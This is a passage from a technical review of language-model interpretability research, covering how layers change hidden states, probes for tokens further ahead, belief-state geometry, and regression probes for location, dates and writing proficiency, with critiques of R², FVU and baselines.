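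*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), measures how much each layer changes the hidden state by the angle between the states before and after the layer. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers rotated the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, while most layers in between rotated it by around 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. For the other tokens, the hidden state hardly changed in the middle layers, and those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents.

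Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This fits the results from the Qwen pair and He and Su's finding that larger models have a decay ratio closer to 1. All three results suggest that each layer does less in a deeper model.

But deeper models may not have proportionally more layers in every phase of processing. The first and last layers of the Pythia models made similarly large changes regardless of the model's depth. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase of the Qwen2.5 models took about the same number of layers at every size, while the middle phase grew by 0.89 layers for each layer added. If the last phase took seven layers in both Qwen models, it would begin 75% of the way through the small model and 85% of the way through the large one. Matching layers by relative depth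 would then be slightly wrong near the end, though the difference would be hard to see in a plot of 28 by 48 layers.

### Do layers build on one another?

Liu and colleagues also split the loss of a language model into parts that depend on width, depth and the amount of training data. Using about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they found that the depth part was proportional to ℓ^(−1.2 ± 0.3), where ℓ is the number of layers. They explain this result, which is close to 1/ℓ, by averaging. If each layer produces a rough estimate of the same quantity and the errors are independent, doubling the number of layers halves the expected squared error of the average.

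Averaging would explain why the middle layers look so similar, but the evidence for it is indirect. In Liu and colleagues' small test networks, layers that followed a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same results, and that different groups of layers may have different functions, with averaging inside each group.

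Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, test more directly whether layers depend on one another. Let g_i(h) be what layer i adds to a hidden state h. For two layers i and j, with i first, they calculate

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

δ is the difference that layer i's output makes to what layer j adds. If the layers worked independently, δ would be zero. For larger groups, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller subsets of the layers can explain, leaving only what requires the whole group.

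They divided the size of this joint effect by the size of the last layer's update. In Pythia-6.9B, training raised the ratio from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six layers. Deleting the joint effect of three layers multiplied the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) by 809, while deleting a random vector of the same size only doubled it. Deleting the joint effect did more damage than deleting the random vector in all seven models, for every group size from two to six.

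This suggests that groups of layers depend on earlier groups, rather than each layer being an independent attempt at the same task. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring layers' updates point in nearly unrelated directions, but this doesn't make the layers independent, since a layer can add something new because of what an earlier layer added. However, Kim and Lim's method may exaggerate the dependence, because leaving out layers creates hidden states that did not occur in training.

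CKA only partly predicted these effects. Pairs of layers with more similar hidden states tended to have weaker joint effects, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. In Amber-7B, however, removing the two neighbouring layers with the most similar hidden states raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it to only 26.9.

### Equal steps and equal importance

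Most of these results are compatible with He and Su's law, because neighbouring layers can do different kinds of work and still improve next-token prediction by similar amounts. The tuned lens's steady improvement gives the law some indirect support, as does the finding that skipping late layers in Llama 3.1 70B changes the output about as much as skipping early ones.

The layer at which a model reaches half of its overall ability to predict the next token depends on how that ability is scored. This conflicts with He and Su's broader conclusion that it is precisely the middle layer. If the law is exact, the middle layer is the halfway point when ability means the logarithm of the prediction residual, but with the logit lens, Lombardo and colleagues' models would not reach that point until the last fifth of their layers.

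He and Su also say that every layer should count as equally important. Pythia-1B is a good test of this claim because they found the law there from about 8,000 training steps onwards. Kim and Lim removed pairs of neighbouring layers from the model's 64,000-step checkpoint. Removing layers 1 and 2 raised its perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing layers 8 and 9 raised it to 76.3. Part of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Even so, anyone deciding which layers to prune needs to know how much their removal raises perplexity, which the prediction residual does not measure.

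## Predicting tokens further ahead

Researchers probe for tokens beyond the next one by pairing each hidden state h(t, ℓ) with the token at position t + k, where k is 2 or more, and fitting a separate probe for each layer and distance k. He and Su did this for k = 2 and found that the fit improved with layer depth. The training loss at each position covers only the next token, so it isn't obvious why hidden states should contain information about later ones.

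In most of these experiments, the target is a token that the model generates. If the model always picks its most probable token, the text so far determines every later token, so a perfect predictor would always be right. The probe's errors then come from the hidden state, the fitting or the limits of a linear map, not from the unpredictability of human writers.

### Scores for distant tokens

Top-5 accuracy is usually the share of cases in which the right token is among the probe's five most probable. Pal and colleagues instead count a success when the probe's first choice is among the model's own five most probable tokens at that position. A probe that ranks the right token fourth, but whose first choice is outside the model's top five, succeeds on the usual measure and fails on theirs.

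Pal and colleagues also report surprisal, which here means −log of the probability that the model gives to the probe's first choice. Surprisal is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so it penalizes a plausible wrong answer less than an absurd one. Unlike cross-entropy, it does not depend on the probe's confidence.

When the target is a future hidden state, the usual score is a normalised squared error. The final hidden state at position t + k − 1 produces the model's prediction for token t + k, so predicting the state well also gives the token. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) divides the error at each distance by the largest error at any distance. Errors of 8, 9 and 10 at increasing distances would become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead divides each error by the variance of its own target.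 If the variances were 16, 10 and 10, the FVUs would be 0.5, 0.9 and 1, which shows much more clearly that the probe works better at short range.

### Future Lens

Pal and colleagues began this line of work with *Future Lens*. They fitted probes at each of GPT-J-6B's 28 layers to predict tokens one to four positions ahead. They trained the probes on 100,000 positions from the Pile, a large collection of text, and tested them on 1,000. They used only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. This probably favours predictable text, so the scores would be lower on text in general.

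As described earlier, the linear probes predict either the future logits or the future final hidden state. With about 24 examples per dimension, a least-squares version of the hidden-state probe would lose only about 4% to overfitting.

A third method uses the model as the decoder. Pal and colleagues take h(t, ℓ) from the original text, run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, and replace the hidden state at the prompt's last position after layer ℓ with h(t, ℓ). The remaining layers then run as usual. The prompt is either an ordinary phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", or ten vectors that they train separately for each layer. They train these vectors to minimise the KL divergence from GPT-J's original prediction, keeping the model's weights fixed.

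The table shows how often each method's first choice matched GPT-J's prediction two tokens ahead. The figures are for layer 14 and combine the published results for short and long tokens, except for the bigram baseline, which uses counts of neighbouring tokens.

| Method | Accuracy two tokens ahead |
|---|---|
| Bigram counts | 20% |
| Ordinary prompt | 20% |
| Linear probe, future hidden state | 25% |
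| Linear probe, future logits | 25% |
| Learned prompt | 49% |

The linear probes beat the bigram counts by only about five percentage points, and with 1,000 test positions each figure has a margin of error of almost three points. The learned prompt is far more accurate, but the run that uses it also receives the intervening token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a linear probe has to predict "York" from the hidden state at "in" alone. The run with the learned prompt also receives "New", so part of its 49% comes from what usually follows "New". A good control would keep the learned prompt and the intervening token but insert a hidden state from an unrelated text. The drop in accuracy would measure how much the original hidden state contributes.

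The learned prompt was most accurate at the middle layers for tokens two or more ahead, and at the last layer for the next token. An inserted state can affect later positions only through the layers that remain. None remain after layer 28, so a state inserted there can affect only the next token, whatever it contains. The results therefore don't show that the middle layers hold the most information about later tokens.

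Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence. Two tokens ahead, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when confidence was above 90%. Names that span several tokens were no easier to predict than other text, with accuracies of 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead, so the method does not work only by completing well-known names.

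### Rhyming couplets

*Where's the Plan?* tests a case in which a token should be predictable long before it appears, and uses ordinary text as a negative control. For the control, the researchers had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue sequences from the Pile, 1,000 for training and 200 for validation. They then fitted linear classifiers to predict tokens at several distances ahead. Top-5 accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than the unigram baseline at any layer.

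This is only weak evidence that the hidden states contain nothing about the eighth token. A classifier for Qwen3-32B has about 778 million weights, but it was probably trained on only about 100,000 positions, given that the validation sequences provided about 21,000. Training on more data might reveal a weak signal.

For the main test, the researchers used 1,200 rhyming couplets written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They removed the second lines and had each model write its own. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the model might end the second with "night". Probes predicted this final word from the hidden state at the end of the first line, at the line break, or at a position in the second line. The final word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet the line-break probe did far better than the probe that predicted eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. It also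 did better than the probes in the second line, which were closer to the final word.

The gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the confidence interval for the gap included zero for every model up to 8 billion parameters but not for the largest model in either family.

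Ordinary text is too weak a baseline for this claim. Anyone who knows that the first line ends in "fright" can guess "night" or "light" without planning a second line, and attention may just have copied the word's sound to the line break, as the study acknowledges. A probe on the embedding alone of the first line's last word would show how much of the score such guesses explain.

To test whether the models use the information at the line break, the researchers ran each model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They then copied a hidden state from the second run into the first, a method called activation patching, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". They used five such pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair at each layer.

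In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. From there, patching the line break worked instead, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48–78%). Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 accounted for most of this effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any single layer. Even patching it at all layers together changed only 1% and 2% of the rhymes, respectively, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. Adding the average difference between two rhyme groups to the hidden states produced the same pattern.

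A strong probe score at the line break could therefore come with a large causal effect or almost none. The negative results in Qwen and Llama are slightly weaker than they look, because the original last word stayed in place during patching. The experiment shows that the line break could not override that word, but the models might still make some use of the line break when the two agree.

### Mutual information instead of probes

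Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the planning horizon in a different way. They trained small GPT-style models on an artificial grammar and on a path-finding task. In the second task, the prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order and the model has to write out a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. They then trained one network to compress all the hidden states of a prompt into a single code from a short list, and another to do the same for the final hidden state at each later position. From the number of times each pair of codes occurred together, they estimated the mutual information,

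I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

which is zero if the two codes are unrelated. They divided by the largest value in each experiment, so only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful.

In the grammar, the information that the prompt's code held about later states fell to about a fifth of its starting value over ten further tokens, but in path-finding it stayed high. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the code held more information about the second node than about the first, which would fit working backwards from the goal.

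With ordinary next-token training, the prompt's code also held 7.6 times as much information about a second correct path, which the model did not write, as about a decoy. On paths with four intermediate nodes, the ratio was only 1.45. A probe for the generated tokens would miss the information about the second path, because that path is never among its targets.

For comparison, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained probes on a larger, 0.3-billion-parameter model of the grammar. The probes were small two-layer networks rather than linear maps. The token probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, and the normalised error for future hidden states hardly changed with distance. They consider these results inconclusive and give two examples of how probe scores can mislead.

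In the first example, X is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, Y₁ is always 0, and Y₂ equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that predicts from X makes no errors on Y₁ and large errors on Y₂, even though X has no mutual information with Y₁ and 1.66 bits with Y₂. This is a good argument against comparing raw errors across targets, but a weaker one against comparing the FVU, which is undefined for Y₁ and 0.82 for Y₂.

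The second example uses explained variance before it is divided by the total variance. Let X and a noise term each have a variance of 1, and let Y be their sum. X then explains a variance of 1 in Y. Multiplying Y by ten raises the explained variance to 100, although the relationship between X and Y is no stronger. R² is 0.5 in both cases, so dividing by the total variance again solves the problem.

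Mutual information is also hard to interpret here, because if the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines every later hidden state. Without compression, the prompt's hidden states would have the maximum possible mutual information with each later state, even if the model had done nothing to prepare for it. Any decline with distance therefore depends on what the compression discards. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The comparison between the grammar and path-finding is more convincing than either curve alone.

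### Preparation, shared features or predictable text

A probe on the hidden state at position t may be able to predict a later token for at least three reasons. The model may have computed something at t because it will be useful later. It may have computed something for the next token that also happens to help with later ones. Or the text may follow such a common pattern that the current token alone is enough to predict the later one. For example, "Barack" is probably followed by "Obama" and then a verb.

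Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first of these pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. They separate the two by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, the loss at position 20 also adjusts the computation at position 10, because position 20 reads the hidden states there through attention, so the model can learn to prepare for later tokens. In their myopic training, later positions still read earlier hidden states, but the losses at later positions no longer adjust the computation that produced those states, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. The rise in loss compared with ordinary training, the myopia gap, measures how much preparation helps.

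They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. Usually it only has to return xₙ, but when the switch is on it has to return

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The value sin(10xₙ) is useful only at positions after n. It has almost no linear correlation with xₙ, so a linear probe cannot calculate it from the input. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, a probe could recover sin(10xₙ) after the first layer, before any later position used it. With the switch on 30% of the time, the normalised loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always predicting zero. The probes' R² values are in-sample, but this makes almost no difference with 50,000 test sequences and a width of 128.

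The results for natural language were very different. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design from scratch on 4.6 million short texts.

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 94% of that reduction. Most of the benefit this small model gets from earlier hidden states therefore comes from features that were already useful for predicting the next token. Preparing for later tokens also seems to make its next-token predictions only slightly worse. When another model supplied the earlier hidden states, so that a new model only had to make the current prediction, the loss fell by only 0.02.

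The gap widened with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models prepare more. But here Wu and colleagues further trained models that had already had ordinary training, so some of the gap may come from disrupting what those models had learned. They also cut all the texts to 64 tokens, which leaves out any preparation over longer distances.

These experiments suggest which baselines a study of distant tokens needs.

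| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Overall token frequencies | The probe has only learned which tokens are common |
| Counts of which token appears k places after the current one | Common word sequences account for the score |
| The same probe on a myopically trained model | Features for the next token account for the score |

*Where's the Plan?* uses the first baseline, and Pal and colleagues use a version of the second. Wu and colleagues compared losses on natural text but did not fit future-token probes there. Fitting linear probes like Pal and colleagues' to both versions of GPT-2 would be a direct test. If the probes did equally well on both, preparation would not be needed to explain their success. None of these baselines shows whether the model uses the information. Testing that still requires interventions such as patching.

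### Regression onto all possible futures

A probe can predict the probabilities of every possible continuation instead of just one later token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with small transformers trained on sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which move randomly between a few unobserved states and emit a token at each move.

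In their simplest example, the process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Call the three stages Z (about to emit 0), O (about to emit 1) and R (about to emit a random bit). Someone who starts watching at an unknown point gives each stage a probability of 1/3. This list of probabilities, η, is the observer's belief state. After a token x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

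where entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process emits x and moves to stage j if it is now in stage i, and **1** is a column of ones.

Suppose the first token is 1. Stage Z could not have emitted it. Stage O always emits a 1 and then moves to R, which contributes a probability of 1/3. Stage R emits a 1 half the time and then moves to Z, which contributes 1/6. Dividing each by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the process is now in R and 1/3 that it is in Z.

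| Tokens seen | Belief in Z, O, R | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally uncertain, but the token after that is not. A model that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference. The belief state keeps it, because the probability of any future sequence x₁, …, xₖ is

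ηT⁽ˣ¹⁾ ⋯ T⁽ˣᵏ⁾**1**

which is a linear function of η. If a linear probe can recover η from the hidden states, another linear probe can recover the probability of any given continuation.

Shai and colleagues tested a process called Mess3, which has three stages and three tokens. At each step it stays in the same stage with probability 0.9, then emits the resulting stage's own token with probability 0.85. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the final 64-dimensional hidden state of a four-layer transformer reproduced the fractal closely, and the fit improved during training. The error was similar when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

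The shuffle test is easy to pass because a regression on 64 dimensions would have an expected R² of only about 0.001 after shuffling, by the formula for useless probes, given Mess3's 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens. Results on Mess3 also can't show that the transformer represents more than the next token, because the next-token probabilities already determine the whole belief state. The probability of each stage's own token is 0.11375 plus 0.65875 times the belief in that stage.

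A second, more informative process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the hidden states of all the layers into one vector. Distances between the recovered belief states matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

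The joined vector has at least 256 dimensions, and there are at most 2,046 different sequences of one to ten bits, so even a useless probe would have an expected R² of 0.13 or more. Shai and colleagues describe a held-out test only for Mess3. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.95 and 0.31, but it may explain some of the advantage of joining the layers. The result also fits either of Wu and colleagues' explanations, since the extra information could be preparation or a by-product of computing the next token.

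A transformer doesn't have to encode the belief state linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without doing so. They also didn't test whether their trained transformers use the belief states. For natural language, nobody can compute the true belief states, and a realistic process would have far more stages than a hidden state has dimensions.

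### Predicting the next hidden state

Predicting each hidden state from the previous one by regression does not require knowing the true process. If zₜ is the hidden state at step t, researchers can fit a map f that minimizes the average of ‖f(zₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖², then apply f repeatedly to predict later states. Hong examines what a small error in this regression implies about token prediction.

Accurate prediction of the next hidden state does not by itself imply that hidden states can predict tokens well. If every hidden state is the same vector, f predicts the next one perfectly, but the best token prediction from that vector is the unigram distribution. Hong shows that a hidden state allows optimal next-token prediction if it determines the true next-token probabilities, and that no readout can make up for information the hidden state lacks. Even a hidden state that meets this condition may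 not be enough to predict later tokens optimally. In the zero-one-random process, which repeats 0, 1 and a fair random bit, a hidden state consisting only of the next-token probabilities meets Hong's condition. But it is the same after "1, 0" and "0, 1", even though the probabilities of later tokens differ.

Good token prediction doesn't guarantee a small error on future hidden states. Suppose one coordinate of z takes a random step with variance v at each position, and the readout doesn't use it. The model can predict tokens optimally while the squared error from this coordinate grows to 8v after eight steps. A probe trained to predict future hidden states would score worse because of this error, even though the coordinate has no effect on the tokens.

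Some growth in error is unavoidable even when every coordinate matters. In Hong's numerical example, each hidden state is a single number, equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1. The best map multiplies by 0.9 at each step. Its squared error is 1 after one step, 4.29 after eight and 5.08 after sixteen. The variance of the hidden state is 5.26, so the FVUs are 0.19, 0.82 and 0.97. No predictor that starts from the same hidden state could do better, because all of this error comes from later noise.

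## Predicting features from hidden states, and hidden states from features

Places, dates and quantities are simpler regression targets than tokens because they have a natural scale. A latitude is already a number, and an error of two degrees is twice as large as an error of one. But a probe's score still depends on which examples are in the test set, and it doesn't measure how much of the hidden states' variance the feature accounts for. An encoding probe can measure this by predicting hidden states from features.

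### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained the best-known regression probes of this kind in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of places, people, works and news events through Llama 2 models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. They used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from that hidden state. Each of their six datasets has about 20,000 to 40,000 names. They put all songs, films and books by the same creator in either the training set or the test set to prevent leaks between the two.

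The table shows results on test data at 60% of the models' depth. The last two columns give the proximity error, the share of names whose predicted location is closer to a place's true location than that place's own predicted location is. Random predictions would give 0.5.

| Dataset | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B | Proximity error, 70B | Proximity error, 70B, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
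| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films, books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks with 256 hidden units never beat the linear probes by more than 0.02, so the linear probes extract nearly everything that these more flexible probes could. The model's own map can still be curved. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes it as a curved sheet, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved structures to some of the same data.

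### Countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could get a high R² even if the hidden states contained no map. Suppose the hidden states only record which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A latitude probe could then give each direction a weight equal to the latitude of that country's centre, and it would predict that latitude for every place in the country. The information about where countries are would come from the probe's training data, not the model.

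This is why Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries. The error for places worldwide more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because it might instead have features for groups of countries.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis for places and historical figures and calculated how well country membership alone predicts a place's coordinates. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.88 that the probes on Llama 2 7B achieved for both. Knowing only the century of a person's death gives an R² very close to 1.

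Barenholtz also held out whole continents. This is a harder test than holding out one country, which usually has neighbours in the training data. Every R² was negative, including −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama 2 7B. When the Americas were held out, the median error in longitude was about 150 degrees.

Dates show the same difference between filling a gap and extrapolating. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. The R² for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, close to the 101 years under a random split, but 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that leaving out a single century made almost no difference.

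The hidden states contain some information about where places lie within countries. The original probe's predictions correlated only weakly with true locations within a country, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that country membership could linearly predict, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its R² was at most 0.01, but its correlations within countries were higher, at 0.55 and 0.53. Differences within countries make up only about 4% of the variance in latitude, so a correlation of 0.55 within countries can explain only about 0.55² × 4% = 1.2% of the total. Ordering places correctly within countries would therefore have improved the original probe's fit very little.

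### Errors in real units

As the bracket counts showed, the same errors give a higher R² when the targets are more spread out. The root mean squared error is the targets' standard deviation times the square root of the FVU. Suppose latitudes have a standard deviation of 2,500 km in the worldwide dataset and 8 km in the New York City one. Llama 2 70B's R² values of 0.91 and 0.36 would then correspond to root mean squared errors of about 750 km and 6.4 km. Gurnee and Tegmark are probably right that the New York score is low because many places there are obscure, but comparing R² values alone would not show how precise the New York predictions are.

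Two probes can also have nearly equal R² on the same test set but very different typical errors. As a baseline, Barenholtz used fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which reflect the words and links around each article's name and involve no language model. These vectors gave an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, and Pythia-2.8B gave 0.77 and 0.81. But the median error was 2,448 km for the article vectors and 1,192 km for Pythia. Pythia's predictions probably include more very large errors, which dominate the sum of squares used in R² and offset its lower median error.

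*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends reading R² alongside the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error for this reason. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) reports an average error of 535 miles for landmarks in Llama 3 8B, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The probe predicted three-dimensional coordinates, which avoids treating longitudes of 179 and −179 degrees as far apart. The average covers only landmarks whose country the model could name, so it would probably be higher for the full dataset.

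Measuring error in real units also has a weakness. An error of 500 km matters much more on the US East Coast than in Siberia, so Gurnee and Tegmark introduced the proximity error. For most targets, R² and the median error are enough, but a local measure like the proximity error is useful when the examples are very unevenly spaced.

### Number sequences

A high R² can be misleading. Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B number sequences in which the repeating steps between neighbouring numbers ranged from 1 to 9, up or down. When asked for the next number, the model had a mean absolute error of 4.27, which is large relative to those steps, yet its R² was 0.9958. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the R² as a sign of strong pattern recognition.

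A rule that ignores the pattern and repeats the last number would do better on R². If all steps are equally likely, its mean squared error is 31.7. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, their variance is about 83,300, so

R² = 1 − 31.7/83,300 = 0.9996

The rule's mean absolute error would be 5, only slightly worse than the model's, so neither figure shows that the model found the pattern. The model may be exactly right most of the time and occasionally badly wrong. The share of exact answers would show whether this is the case.

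The same issue affects the probes. For the steps, whose standard deviation is about 5.6, an R² of 0.8 means a typical error of 2.5. For the numbers themselves, it would mean a typical error of 129. Chowdhury and colleagues also report the mean absolute error at each layer. For the step stored at the 27th token, this error dropped sharply after layer 7 as R² rose, then both scores stayed fairly stable through layer 16.

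R² for the last number in the sequence fell after layer 8, and the error grew. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the number becomes mixed with other information. The change may be smaller than it looks, because overfitting multiplies these probes' held-out FVU by about 11. If the FVU of the best possible probe rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the measured FVU would rise from 0.11 to 0.56.

Patching gives better evidence that the model uses the steps. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the model on a sequence containing only the number 100, and copied in hidden states and the final token's attention queries from a sequence with a pattern. Copying the hidden state at the 27th token from about layer 14 onwards made the model more likely to answer 100 plus the stored step.

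### A model's earlier prediction as the target

A probe's target can also be a number that the model produced earlier. The blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* describes a quick experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. At position t − 1, the model gives a logit to every possible next token, and at position t it receives the actual token. The experiment used least squares to predict the actual token's earlier logit from the hidden state at position t. R² was above 0.6 in every layer in the second half of the model except the last.

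This suggests that the later layers carry some information about how well the last prediction went. The post says this could explain another finding, that a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B linearly represents the order in which it saw its training data, since the model may better predict data it saw more recently.

A logit is an imperfect measure of accuracy because the token's probability also depends on the other logits. Predicting the log-probability instead would fix this. Common tokens may also tend to get higher logits, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the current token. Comparing the probe with each token's average logit would address this. The post mentions no held-out data, so its R² values may also be somewhat inflated.

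### Writing proficiency in new corpora

Random splits can also hide a probe's dependence on the source of the texts. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 texts by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. They reduced the texts' proficiency ratings on a European scale to five levels, from A1 for beginners to C+. They then trained five kinds of probe to predict the level from the hidden states of seven embedding models.

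Their main score was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises each error by the square of its size. They tested the probes first on a random 20% of the texts, then on a whole corpus they had left out of the training data.

| Predictor | Random split | Left-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

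The surface features were text length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes' advantage over these features shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Non-linear probes lost accuracy too, and larger models did not reliably transfer better. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had mostly learned properties of the corpora, such as language, topic and type of task.

The distribution of levels in the corpora makes this plausible. The Italian corpus has almost no texts above B1, and one of the English corpora has almost none below it. The corpora's published counts imply that predicting each text's level as the average for its corpus would give an R² of 0.17. Exam topics could raise this further, because beginners and advanced learners within a corpus often write about different things.

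But the spread of the target may explain part of the drop. The next table is for a hypothetical probe with a mean squared error of 0.5 everywhere, which means its predictions are typically off by about 0.7 of a level.

| Texts | Variance of the levels | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All nine corpora together | 1.21 | 0.59 |
| Portuguese (COPLE2) | 1.96 | 0.75 |
| Arabic (ZAEBUC) | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Italian (MERLIN) | 0.33 | −0.54 |

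Averaged over the nine corpora, this probe's R² would be 0.27, less than half the score on the mixed texts, although its errors are the same size. Kappa also depends on the spread, so the fairest comparison would score both kinds of probe on the same corpus. Spread probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the surface features' score fell by 0.110 on the same narrower ranges, while the probes' fell by 0.208. The probes' errors were also of a different kind. On left-out corpora, the linear probe on Qwen3-4B often predicted levels outside the scale, especially after layer 25.

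Overfitting may also have contributed. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan note that linear regression did unusually badly on Qwen3-8B. With a random split, the regression fitted 4,096 weights to about 4,800 training texts. Linear regression averaged 0.46 to 0.53 on the three models with hidden states of this width, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 on the four narrower models. One would expect this pattern from a regression with little or no penalty on its weights.

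### A decodable feature with 1% of the variance

A probe can score well on a feature that accounts for very little of the hidden states' variance. In Barenholtz's data, century membership accounted for less than 4% of the variance of the hidden states for historical figures, but removing it lowered the R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.00 in Llama 2 7B.

To see how predicting features from hidden states differs from predicting hidden states from features, suppose a speech model has two-dimensional hidden states that depend on who is speaking and whether the sound is a vowel.

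| Speaker | Sound | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Vowel | (10, 1) |
| Anna | Consonant | (10, −1) |
| Ben | Vowel | (−10, 1) |
| Ben | Consonant | (−10, −1) |

A decoding probe for the vowel needs only the second coordinate and makes no errors, so its FVU is 0. A decoding probe for the speaker also has an FVU of 0. But the speaker contributes a variance of 100 to the hidden state and the vowel a variance of 1, so the vowel accounts for 1/101, or about 1%, of the total. An encoding probe that predicts the hidden state from the vowel alone would therefore have an FVU of about 0.99, and one that uses only the speaker would have an FVU of about 0.01.

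More generally, let a feature y with variance σ² add y·w to the hidden state, where w is a fixed direction, and let the rest of the hidden state be uncorrelated with y. Then

R² of the decoding probe = σ² wᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ w

share of variance = σ² ‖w‖² / tr(Σ_h)

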